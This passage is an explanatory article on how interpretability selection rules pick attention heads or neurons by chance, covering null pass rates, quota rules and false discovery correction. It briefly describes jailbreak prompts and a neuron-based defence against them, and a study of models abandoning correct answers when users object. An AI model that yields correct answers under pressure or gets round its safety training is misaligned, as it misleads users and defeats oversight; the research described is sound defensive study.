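# Component selection criteria in interpretability that are satisfied by chance

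## What does it mean for a component to pass a selection rule by chance?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. In much of this work, researchers measure something about every part of a network, select the parts that stand out, and then switch those parts off or strengthen them to see whether the network behaves differently. Many model editing methods, which aim to change one behaviour of a trained model without affecting the rest, use the same procedure. Some selection rules would pick out many parts even if the measurements had nothing to do with the behaviour being studied, and this problem is easy to miss.

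### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from some tokens to others. At the word "it", for example, a head might copy information from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It is made up of neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the token's list, in proportion to how strongly the input activates that neuron.

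Heads and neurons add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define it as the original embedding plus the output of all the previous layers. They also show that one can treat the heads in a layer as independent, each adding its own term. A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution without changing the other heads in that layer, although later layers will receive a different input.

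A component here is any part of a model that researchers can score and change separately, whether a head, a neuron or a whole layer. Small research models have 144 heads and larger ones have well over a thousand. A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. With so many components, at least one will always look unusual.

### Score, rule, intervention

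*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers that first locate components and then act on them. It describes the simplest methods in three steps. First, the method gives each component a numerical score. Next, a selection rule uses the scores to choose a set of components, usually by keeping every component whose score reaches a threshold or by keeping the top *k*. Finally, an intervention changes the chosen components.

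Suppose a household with a high electricity bill measures each appliance's consumption (the score), selects the five that use the most (the selection rule) and unplugs them (the intervention). A lower next bill would not show that those five had caused the high one. The rule would have selected five appliances whatever the cause, even a mistake by the power company, and unplugging almost any five lowers a bill somewhat. A rule that always returns a fixed number or share of components is a quota rule.

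These scores are common:

- Probe accuracy: researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to guess a label (say, whether a film review is positive) from a component's activations, the numbers it produces on a given text, and record how often the guess is right.
- Attention mass: the share of a head's attention that falls on tokens of interest, such as the image tokens in a model that takes both pictures and text.
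- Ablation effect: the change in the model's output when researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value.
- Activation patching: researchers overwrite an activation with one saved from a run on another input and observe the effect on the output.
- Gradient attribution: a calculation from the slope of the output with respect to each activation, which estimates the effect of a change without making the change.

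Patching is the least intuitive of these. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among its other names. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position they replace the activation with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two cases.

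These scores differ considerably as evidence about causes. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak, because a label can be readable from a component even if the model never uses the component for that purpose. They rate ablation and patching as strong but computationally intensive. Gradients fall in between. They take little compute, but they describe the effects of small changes, and removing a head is a large change. A score's strength as causal evidence doesn't settle whether the selection rule is good, because a rule that selects the top forty components will always find forty, even when it ranks them by ablation effect.

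### How many would pass anyway

A component can pass a selection rule by chance because of the sample of prompts, the random numbers used in the training run, the way a dataset happens to line up with its labels, or the large number of components that researchers search through. Measurement noise is not a source, because a transformer with fixed weights produces the same activations every time it processes the same prompt, apart from rounding errors.

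Estimating how often components pass a selection rule by chance requires a null, which is an exactly stated situation in which the scores carry no information about the behaviour of interest. The null pass rate is the expected share of components that satisfy the rule under a stated null. Shuffling the prompt labels gives one null and replacing the model's trained weights with random ones gives another, and their pass rates can differ. A false positive is a component that passes although it has no connection with the behaviour.

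The number of heads that meet a criterion cannot be interpreted without knowing the criterion's null pass rate. Suppose a paper reports that 40 heads met its criterion in a model with 800 heads. If the null pass rate is 5%, we should expect 40 heads to pass even when there is nothing to find. Anything from about 28 to 52 would be unremarkable if the heads varied independently, and the true range is probably wider because heads tend to vary together. If the null pass rate is 0.1%, we should expect fewer than one head to pass by chance, so 40 is a striking result. If it is 20%, we should expect 160 heads to pass by chance, and the low count would need explaining.

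Even in the 5% case, some of the 40 heads might matter a great deal, and the count is not evidence for or against this.

The null pass rate differs from the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the components that a rule selects. With a null pass rate of 1% in the same model, about eight heads would pass by chance, so if 40 pass in total, the false discovery rate is roughly 20%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, chooses its cutoff to hold the false discovery rate at a level fixed in advance. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) notes that "a ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top". The number of heads that pass a quota rule is therefore uninformative, since a "top 40" contains 40 heads by construction.

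### Reliable, selective, effective

A study that selects components by a rule raises three separate questions, and a good answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. The first is whether the score is reliable, meaning that it ranks components in much the same order on new prompts. The second is whether the rule is selective, meaning that fewer or weaker components pass when the null hypothesis is true. The third is whether the intervention works, meaning that changing the chosen components changes the behaviour. If the claim is about those components in particular, changing them should affect the behaviour more than changing other components would.

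*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports evidence on reliability and selectivity for a model with 144 heads. The evidence of reliability is that the ranking of heads by ablation effect was very stable between one set of prompts and a second, held-out set, with a rank correlation of 0.974 (1 would mean an identical order). To test selectivity, the paper compared the average held-out effect of the top five heads from the first set with two collections of 1,000 matched control draws. The five heads had a larger effect than the controls in both comparisons, with a p-value of 0.001 each time, about the lowest that 1,000 draws can yield. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true.) These comparisons are evidence of selectivity in a way that the top-five list alone is not, because any ranking of the heads would have a top five.

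The paper also checked whether the ablation removed the intended head. A natural way to program "zero out this head" is to zero a slice of the attention block's output, but the block has mixed its heads together by then, so this deletes part of the mixture and leaves much of the intended head in place. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of top five heads had no head in common. The faulty version makes the same mistake on every prompt, so it could presumably still have produced a repeatable ranking, and checking for stability would not have revealed the error.

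### The dead salmon

Brain imaging researchers worried about chance selection long before interpretability researchers did. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal while the subject performs a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling.

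Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if its signal differed between photographs and rest at p < 0.001. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. If the voxels were independent, about eight should pass by chance (8,064 × 0.001; the poster does not give this figure). Eight is only a rough estimate, because the voxels are not independent and the analysis ignored groups of fewer than three. No active voxels remained when the researchers controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate (the probability of even one false positive in the whole set of tests), even after they relaxed both limits from 5% to 25%.

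The target was common practice. In a journal article of the same title, the four researchers counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had corrected for the number of tests. They found 193 out of 260 in *NeuroImage* and 9 out of 42 at one conference poster session. Many of the others relied on a stricter cutoff together with a minimum cluster size. The article cites simulations in which one such rule (p < 0.005 and at least ten adjoining voxels) produced "significant" clusters from pure noise almost every time, which no one could have learned from reading the rule.

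The article also warns of the non-independence error, in which a researcher selects voxels because they correlate strongly with some measure, then reports the strength of that correlation in the same data. Even if the voxels are the right ones, the reported correlation is too high, because the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to raise it. Picking heads by their ablation effect and then reporting that effect on the same prompts is the same error. The effect has to be measured on fresh data, since correcting for multiple tests does not remove the bias.

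### From the scanner to the network

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and some worse ones. They use "dead salmon" narrowly, for a case where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Their simplest example is a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 IMDb film reviews and tested many directions in its activations for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Some passed at p < 0.05. A probe on the activations also did better than one might expect from an untrained network.

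Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations, as Méloux and colleagues say, but it would not eliminate the probe results. A network with random weights scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still partly recover the words of a review, and with them many clues to its sentiment. A probe that beats guessing may therefore have found only information that was already in the text.

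Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, to be reported with its uncertainty and tested against an explicit alternative. In the version they try out, one runs the same method on the real network and on *B* randomised copies, and records the same measure of success each time. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that do at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

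The smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099 with 100 copies and 0.048 with 20, so 20 copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to sentiment probes on the trained BERT, using 1,000 reviews and 100 randomised copies of the model. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised copies. Training may still have added information about sentiment, since the advantage over the randomised copies grew in the later layers and a larger test might have detected it. Some layers did pass the test on other tasks. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the middle layers beat the randomised copies. For the locations of places, in a small model called Pythia-160m, the final layers clearly beat copies that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights after them. Méloux and colleagues add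 that the layers that failed on parts of speech may well hold the information, since much of it is present in the embeddings and the test measures only the trained network's gain over a random one.

They also describe a difficulty that no test against chance would remove. Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so removing either one alone changes nothing and both have an ablation effect of zero. Asking for the smallest sufficient explanation doesn't help, because there are two equally small ones. Only a further intervention settles the matter. When the input is 0, forcing either component to 1 changes the output to 1, so a correct account has to include both.

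## How many components does each kind of rule select when there is nothing to find?

For most selection rules, we can calculate the null pass rate in a few lines of arithmetic from the rule's wording and an assumed distribution of scores, without access to a model. Our example is an invented transformer with 1,024 attention heads, the same number as Mistral-7B. Each head has one score, such as its average ablation effect, and no head has any special connection with the behaviour under study, so every head a rule selects is a false positive.

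All counts for this invented model are calculated. Counts from real networks appear under the name of the paper that measured them. The expected count is the null pass rate times the number of heads, 1,024, even if the heads are not independent. The ranges around it assume independence, so they are probably too narrow.

### Rules about the sign of an effect

The weakest rule keeps every head whose effect has the predicted sign, such as every head whose removal makes the correct answer less likely. If chance effects are positive as often as negative, half of the heads, or 512, pass on average. If the heads are also independent, the count would be between about 480 and 544 in 95% of studies.

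Some rules add a second sign condition. If the two scores have nothing to do with each other, a quarter of the heads satisfy both, or 256. Two scores for the same head usually do have something to do with each other, though. If they are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

P(both have the right sign) = 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π).

The formula follows from writing the two scores as combinations of two independent normal variables and plotting those variables as a point in the plane. The point's direction from the origin is uniformly random. Each condition holds on one side of a line through the origin, so both hold inside a wedge between two lines. The wedge's angle is π/2 + arcsin(*r*), which is a right angle when *r* = 0 and widens as *r* grows. Dividing this angle by 2π gives the pass rate. At *r* = 0.8 the pass rate is 0.398, or about 407 heads. At *r* = 1 the second condition excludes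 no further heads, so 512 pass.

A correlation can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a researcher measures each head under conditions A and B and in a baseline run C, and keeps the heads for which A and B both exceed C. Subtracting the same baseline twice produces a correlation of 0.5, even if the three measurements are independent and equally noisy. The formula then gives exactly one third, or 341 heads. There is a quicker route to the same answer: a head passes when C is the smallest of three random numbers, and that happens one time in three. (Combining more prompts or criteria changes the rate again, by an amount that depends on how the rule combines them.)

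### Fixed cut-offs

If every head's average effect is exactly zero and a researcher tests each head at the 5% level, about 51 heads will pass, usually between 37 and 65. These figures assume that the p-values are accurate. If the test underestimates the noise, more heads will pass.

Another common cut-off is the mean of all the heads' scores plus two standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% lie above it, so 23 heads pass. The cut-off moves with the data, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which heads pass. The count therefore depends only on the shape of the distribution. A flat distribution yields no heads, and an exponential one, which has a long right tail, yields 51. No distribution can yield more than 204, because Cantelli's inequality limits the share above this cut-off to one fifth. Heavy tails often raise the count, but extreme scores also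 increase the standard deviation, which raises the cut-off. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, has much heavier tails than the normal but yields only 21 heads.

In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) used this rule to choose heads for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their score measures how well a list of relevant words, such as insults, accounts for a head's output. Across three tasks, the rule selected 41 or 42 heads in Mistral-7B and between 32 and 44 in Llama-8B, out of 1,024 in each model. Those counts exceed 23, but this is weak evidence of anything, because a score that cannot fall below zero can easily have a long right tail.

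When Tallini and colleagues fitted the toxicity version on a different collection of comments, the rule selected only 19 heads in each of these models. Steering those 19 heads still cut toxicity in Mistral-7B by 85%, compared with 92% for the 42 heads chosen earlier. In eight of nine comparisons, the method also did better than steering the same number of heads chosen by probe accuracy. These steering results support the method, but the number of heads selected is not further evidence for it.

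The same formula can also be too strict, as Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They looked for heads whose output predicts whether a model will drop a correct answer when the user objects. They scored each head from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing. For each head, they shuffled the labels 200 times and set the cut-off at the mean plus two standard deviations of that head's shuffled scores.

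The best of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840 and failed because its cut-off was 0.924. Yet the best head in the whole network scored above 0.821 in only 5% of the shuffles. A cut-off for one head should be lower than a cut-off for the best of 784, but 150 heads had cut-offs above 0.821. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy tails, but a long upper tail can't be the whole explanation, since it would have raised the 0.821 as well. Whatever the cause, a mean and a standard deviation described these shuffled scores badly, and Aamir and Bin Adil recommend using the shuffled maximum instead.

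### Quota rules

In the invented model, "take the top 20" selects 20 heads and "take the lowest 1%" selects 10, because a quota rule always selects its quota. A statement like "only 1% of heads were needed" is therefore not evidence either if the researcher chose the 1%.

Which heads fill the quota can still be informative. Two unrelated lists of 20 heads share 20 × 20 / 1,024 = 0.39 heads on average, so an overlap of four or five would be surprising. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) compares the lists from two training runs for each of two video generators. In the smaller model, the lists contained 12 and 14 heads and shared four positions, against 0.375 expected by chance (p = 0.00026). In the larger model, they contained 33 and 20 heads and shared five positions, against 1.12 expected by chance (p = 0.0035).

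One can easily and accidentally understate the probability of getting a result by chance. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads selected by ablation in Gemma 4 31B all rank in the top 38 of 192 for copying text. Four random heads would all rank that high with probability 0.0013. Allowing for a free choice among three scores and three list lengths raises this to 0.013. Ablation had also selected a fifth head, which ranked 114th, and the probability that at least four of five random heads reach the top 38 is 0.006. All three probabilities are small, but the first makes the result look strongest.

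An overlap above chance shows that a ranking repeats, but the ranking may not be specific to the behaviour, because heads that matter for nearly everything will rank high on both lists.

### On one list but not on the other

A rule for finding heads specific to condition A often takes the top *K* heads on A and discards those also in the top *K* on B. If the two rankings are unrelated, a head on the first list has probability *K*/*N* of being on the second, where *N* is the number of heads. The rule therefore keeps *K* − *K*²/*N* heads on average. With *K* = 20 and *N* = 1,024, that is 19.6 heads, so comparing with B removes almost none.

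Unrelated rankings are an unlikely null for two tasks run on the same network. A more realistic one is that every head matters equally for A and B, and that the two rankings differ only because each includes some noise. No head is then specific to A, and the rule ought to select none. If the scores are jointly normal, the expected numbers are:

| Correlation between the scores on A and B | Heads left from the top 20 |
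|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 3 |

Eight heads look specific to A even at a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent. Most of these heads are near the cut-off, where a little noise can move a head from 18th place to 25th.

The rankings in *Characterize Then Distill* suggest how large the effect is in a real network. They order 1,600 heads by their influence on a model's choice of diagnosis codes for hospital patients. Rankings for the same kind of choice, but with fewer candidate codes in the prompt, shared 31 or 32 of their top 40 heads with the originals. Unrelated rankings would share one on average. The set-difference rule would select eight or nine heads from such a pair, even though both rankings concern the same kind of choice. Some of those heads may reflect the changed prompt, so this is only a rough guide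 to the noise.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg correction

A 5% test on each of 1,024 heads lets about 51 through, and the usual remedy is a stricter cut-off. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. That makes even one false positive unlikely, at the price of missing many real effects. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a milder procedure:

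1. Compute a p-value for each of the *m* components and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose *q*, the share of false positives to tolerate among the selected components. The usual choice is 5%.
3. Give the *i*-th smallest p-value the limit *i* × *q*/*m*.
4. Find the largest *i* whose p-value is within its limit. Select that component and every component with a smaller p-value.

Their worked example is a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons. The nine smallest p-values run from 0.0001 to 0.0459, so all nine would pass an uncorrected 5% test. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and three pass. Under the new procedure, the limit rises by 0.0033 with each successive p-value. The fourth p-value, 0.0095, is within its limit of 0.0133. The fifth, 0.0201, exceeds its limit of 0.0167, and every larger p-value also exceeds its own limit. Four comparisons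 pass, and the fourth compares death rates.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, their procedure keeps the expected share of false positives among its selections to at most *q* times the share of tested null hypotheses that are true. When every average effect in the invented model is exactly zero, the procedure selects no heads in about 95% of studies and averages 0.06 heads per study, so it works very well on this null. Heads in one network are not independent, so the proof does not strictly cover them, but this is the less serious problem.

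### When hardly any effect is exactly zero

Removing a head from a trained network nearly always changes the output a little, whatever the input text. So the hypothesis "this head's mean effect is exactly zero" is false for nearly every head, and rejecting it is correct. The guarantee still holds, but it limits only how many heads with exactly zero effect are selected, and hardly any such heads exist.

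We can use the invented model to see how fast this happens. Suppose each head has a small true effect, drawn at random independently of the behaviour, and the standard deviation of these effects across heads is a tenth of the variation from one prompt to the next.

| Prompts | Heads with p < 0.05 | Heads left after Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 170 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 568 | 511 |
| 10,000 | 866 | 860 |

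The correction removes most of the heads at 100 prompts but only six at 10,000. With more data, the test gets better at detecting effects that aren't of interest, so nearly every p-value is small. The largest *i* that qualifies in step 3 of the procedure is then close to *m*, so its limit is close to *q*, the uncorrected cut-off.

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, described this problem in psychology. As a study gains power, the chance of a significant difference in the predicted direction approaches one half, so success is very weak evidence for the theory. In the invented model with 10,000 prompts, about 433 heads would be significant with the right sign. With more data, the number approaches 512, the number the sign rule selects.

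*Characterize Then Distill* also measures this problem, in a model with 1,600 heads. The test used positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a diagnosis code, and treated a random letter as the "right answer" at each one. Under Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, 309 heads still counted as favouring the random letter and 282 as opposing it, which is 37% of all heads. The paper attributes this to some heads sharpening or flattening the model's preferences among letters at any position, which shifts the score for a random letter too.

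Subtracting each head's effect at these positions solved the calibration problem. When half of the positions served as the baseline for the other half, the procedure selected no heads. But the selection was still large for the first letter of a diagnosis code, where 429 heads had a significant positive effect and 546 a significant negative one, together 61% of the network. The paper therefore selects heads by the size of their effect and then checks them by intervention.

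An earlier score in the same project performed worse. It measured how closely a head's output pointed in a fixed direction, and every head had its own stable tendency to point towards or away from any given direction. With Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, the test selected at least one head in all 800 trials in which there was nothing to find, while a calibrated test would have done so in about 80.

In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, too, the correction accounts for little of the selection. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% alone retains most of the heads, while a separate requirement, a net rise of more than 0.1 in the measured quantity, retains a small minority. The paper calls the 5% nominal because no one has established that the p-values are calibrated.

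### A loose threshold or a badly chosen null

A rule can select too many components because its threshold is too loose or because its null is badly chosen. A stricter threshold fixes the problem when the null is sensible but chance scores often pass, as with the sign rule. But when the null is false for most components for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, a stricter threshold shortens the list without making the remaining heads any more relevant.

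In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), the components are pairs of heads, and the score measures how well the directions in which one head writes line up with those from which a later head reads. The null assumes that the two sets of directions are randomly oriented relative to each other. A pair passes if its score is at least two standard deviations above the chance level. In networks with random weights, only 2–3% of pairs lie that far out on either side, about what a normal distribution would give, so few pairs pass by chance. In trained GPT-2, 47% of pairs pass.

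Raising the threshold would not help much. The typical pair that passes lies 15 to 18 standard deviations above chance, so even a cut-off of 15 standard deviations would keep nearly a quarter of all pairs. Training has moved almost every pair away from a random orientation, and another 42% lie significantly below chance. Wang therefore changed the null, comparing each pair with other pairs of the same type that are the same number of layers apart. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections, or 3.7%.

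Aamir and Bin Adil had the same problem with shuffled labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer beat their own shuffled cut-off, against 25% in the middle third of the network. First-layer heads have barely begun to process the text and cannot represent a decision to give in to the user, but they can respond to the wording of the user's objection, which differed between the cases being compared. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the wording as well as with the decision, so a head can beat the shuffled scores on wording alone.

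Wang's fix comes from statistics. In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, Efron (2004) distinguishes a theoretical null, derived from the mathematics of the test, from an empirical null, fitted to the central bulk of the observed scores. In a study of HIV drugs and viral mutations, 444 tests yielded 53 interesting cases under the theoretical null and 35 under the empirical null. Unrecorded differences between patients had probably widened the whole distribution of scores. Shuffling did not reproduce the extra width. The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.965, compared with 1.20 for the central bulk of the real scores.

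An empirical null can miss real effects when they are common. Efron assumes that at most about 10% of the cases are interesting. If a behaviour involved a third of a network's heads, much of their contribution would be included in the fitted background, and the rule would select only the most extreme heads. A head that passes is unusual among heads, which is a narrower finding than "this head takes part in the behaviour".

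### The rules side by side

| Rule | Null | Expected number of 1,024 heads | What would be informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect has the right sign | Positive and negative effects equally likely | 512 | A count well outside 480–544, with a wider margin if heads vary together |
| Right sign on two scores | Jointly normal scores with correlation *r* | 256 at *r* = 0; 407 at *r* = 0.8 | A count above the formula's value for the correlation that noise and shared baselines produce |
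| Significant at 5% | Every mean effect exactly zero | 51 | Many more heads than the same test selects on text where the behaviour is absent |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | Every mean effect exactly zero, independent tests | None in 95% of studies | Effects larger than the same heads have on unrelated text |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | Normal scores unrelated to the behaviour | 23 | Higher scores than the same heads get for an unrelated behaviour |
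| Top 20, or lowest 1% | Any | 20, or 10 | A larger effect on fresh prompts than comparable heads have |
| Top 20 on A but not on B | Unrelated rankings | 19.6 | A gap between A and B that persists on fresh prompts |
| Top 20 on A but not on B | Noisy copies of one ranking, correlation 0.9 | 8 | A gap between A and B larger than between two reruns of A |

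## Which published rules are passed by many components under a null?

A calculated pass rate depends on an assumed distribution of scores, which may differ from the distribution in a trained network. It is safer to run the rule on the network itself in a case where it should select nothing. Only one of the papers below reports such a measurement in full. For most of the other rules, the pass rate follows from the rule's wording, and for one it is unknown. The papers do not state the figures marked "calculated", which are derived from a rule's wording or a paper's counts.

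### Heads that matter where nothing is decided

The measurement comes from *Characterize Then Distill*, whose main model, Qwen3-14B, reads a patient's discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasons in writing, and names the codes that apply. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so it chooses the first letter, which stands for a broad clinical area, in a single token. At that token, the paper computes a margin, which is the log odds the model gives the letter it wrote against all other letters. A head's importance is the drop in this margin when the head's output is replaced with its average over the document.

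The null test treats a random letter as the "right answer" at 20 random positions per document in ordinary prose, each at least eight tokens from any code. Of the 1,600 heads, 591 passed in one direction or the other. The 16 strongest heads at these positions lowered the odds of the random letter by about 15% on removal, compared with about 23% for the 16 strongest at real choices (from average effects of 0.16 and 0.26 on the logarithmic scale).

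After subtracting these effects, the ten highest heads kept their ranks. The heads that were strongest at the null positions were mostly different, and the two top-40 lists had one head in common, as expected from unrelated rankings. The top of the ranking therefore survived the correction, even though the number of significant heads was almost useless as evidence.

The corrected test selected no heads when one half of the null positions served as the baseline for the other half. This is a good check on the p-values, but two random halves of the same positions should have equal averages whatever the heads do, so it doesn't show that the effects left over at real choices concern the choice of a code. Some heads may, for example, sharpen the model's preferences, raising the margin of a letter the model favours and lowering the margin of one it does not. Subtracting the second effect from the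 first would then increase the head's score instead of cancelling it. This follows from the definitions, and how many heads it applies to is unknown.

Better evidence comes from intervening on whole sets of heads. The paper removes a set and records the share of the margin lost, where a value above 1 means the model now prefers another letter. It also transplants the set's outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the model had chosen a different letter, and records how much this restores the original choice.

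| Set of heads | Share of margin lost on removal | Share of choice restored by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lowest 8 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Top 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Random 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lowest 100 | 1.57 | −0.33 |

The top eight heads do far better than eight random heads on both measures. But removing the 100 lowest-ranked heads does as much damage as removing the 100 highest-ranked. The paper attributes this to heads with large general effects among the lowest-ranked 100. At this size, only the transplant still distinguishes the highest-ranked set from the lowest-ranked one, so a comparison with random heads alone would have made the removal result look more specific than it was.

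In an earlier simulation of pure noise from the same project, 13 heads passed Benjamini–Hochberg with p-values from a bootstrap (recomputing the average on many random resamples of the documents). The paper attributes this to the coarseness of the p-values. With 1,000 resamples, no p-value can lie between 0 and 0.001, and a p-value of 0 passes any threshold.

The other failure was the score based on a fixed direction, which the project abandoned. One head was among the top 20 by that score in 42 of the 100 documents, compared with about one document expected if the rankings were unrelated (calculated). A researcher who tested only for repeatability would have accepted this head, but it came only 128th in the later ranking by effect on the first letter.

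### Significance tests that most components pass

In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, the score describes how a head changes over training. The heads in question pass information between the 16 frames of a video, and the paper measures how concentrated each head's attention is, from 0 (spread evenly over the frames) to 1 (all on one frame). A head has to meet two conditions:

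1. Its concentration over training fits a line with one bend better than a straight line, by a margin that is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. The p-value comes from 20,000 simulated curves, each a straight trend plus noise that partly carries over from one checkpoint to the next.
2. Its concentration rises by more than 0.1 between the first checkpoint and the last.

The paper gives the number of heads that meet each condition in its four main runs, two for each of two model sizes. The last column is calculated.

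| Run | Heads | Significant bend | Rise above 0.1 | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, A | 448 | 232 | 28 | 16 | 15 |
| 760M, B | 448 | 226 | 69 | 23 | 35 |
| 1.03B, A | 588 | 369 | 153 | 75 | 96 |
| 1.03B, B | 588 | 496 | 44 | 26 | 37 |

Between 50% and 84% of the heads have a significant bend. These results come from real training, so they are not a null pass rate. The last column shows that in three of the four runs, fewer heads meet both conditions than would be expected if the conditions were independent. Over all four runs, the test passes 48% of the heads that rise by more than 0.1 and 67% of the others (calculated). This is probably because a falling curve can also have a bend, and attention became less concentrated in most heads.

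The simulated null is also doubtful. It treats the checkpoints as evenly spaced, although the number of training steps between them grows, and the paper's own checks suggest that the test rejects a true null more often than its nominal level. The paper therefore uses the test only for screening and relies on the size of the rise and on repetition across runs. Many heads lie close to the size threshold of 0.1, so small differences between runs can change which heads are selected. In two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, 75 heads were selected in one and 26 in the other.

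Repetition across runs also needs a carefully chosen null. In the smaller model, the two runs selected five of the same heads, against 0.82 expected by chance. All five were in the first block, where each run had selected 8 of the 16 heads. Two random sets of eight would share four on average (calculated), so an overlap of five is unremarkable (p = 0.31). Both runs selected many heads in the first block, but they did not consistently select the same ones.

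A test of whether the selected heads matter was inconclusive. Removing ten of them lowered the measured error between frames about as much as removing ten random heads did. The error presumably fell in both cases because the removals also reduced motion in the videos, and the error measure rises and falls with motion.

A significance test also does little of the selecting in a method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chat model's safety training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, look for neurons that respond to harmful requests and hold them at the average value they take on such requests, which prompts the model to refuse. They record each neuron's activation on 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless instructions and 200 exam questions, and select neurons in four steps:

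1. The average must be higher on harmful requests than on harmless instructions.
2. The difference must be significant under a *t*-test with Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, applied across all neurons in the model.
3. The average on exam questions must lie no more than halfway from the harmless average to the harmful one.
4. Of the neurons that remain, the method keeps the top 1,000 or 2,500 (twice as many in the largest model), ranked by how often a random harmful request activates the neuron more than a random harmless one.

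With shuffled labels, the second step would pass no neurons in about 95% of cases if the neurons were independent (calculated), leaving none to fill the quota. This protects the method against chance selection, whereas a plain top-2,500 rule would still select 2,500 neurons.

It is more vulnerable to a different null. The harmful and harmless prompts come from separate collections, HarmBench and Alpaca, which may differ in style and subject as well as in harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues say that the two sets differ statistically on almost every neuron, so they select a fixed number of neurons instead of using a threshold. With 200 prompts in each set, a mean difference of 0.2 standard deviations is enough for p < 0.05, and a neuron with that difference ranks a harmful request above a harmless one only 56% of the time (both figures are calculated).

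Two collections of harmless prompts in different styles would probably fill the quota as well, though this is a prediction. The third step would remove neurons that also respond to exam questions, but not neurons that respond to a turn of phrase found only in the harmful collection.

The procedure certifies at most that a neuron's average differs between the two collections, although the paper's subtitle describes the neurons as "statistically certified". Strictly, the guarantee covers the full set of neurons that pass the second step, not a subset chosen afterwards. The defence itself works well, cutting the average success rate of four kinds of attack to 2% or less while lowering scores on a benchmark of general answer quality by 0.5% to 5.3%.

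### Language neurons and the lowest 1%

Multilingual models seem to have neurons that serve particular languages, and a common way to find them is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied it to 21 languages. For each neuron and language *k*, the method records the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive. Dividing these shares by their sum over all languages gives numbers *s*ₖ that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

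LAPE = −Σ *s*ₖ log *s*ₖ.

A neuron's entropy is highest when it is equally active in every language and zero when it is active in only one. Gurgurov and colleagues consider only neurons whose activity exceeds the 95th percentile in at least one language. They then keep the lowest 1% to 5% by entropy and assign each neuron to the languages in which it exceeds that percentile.

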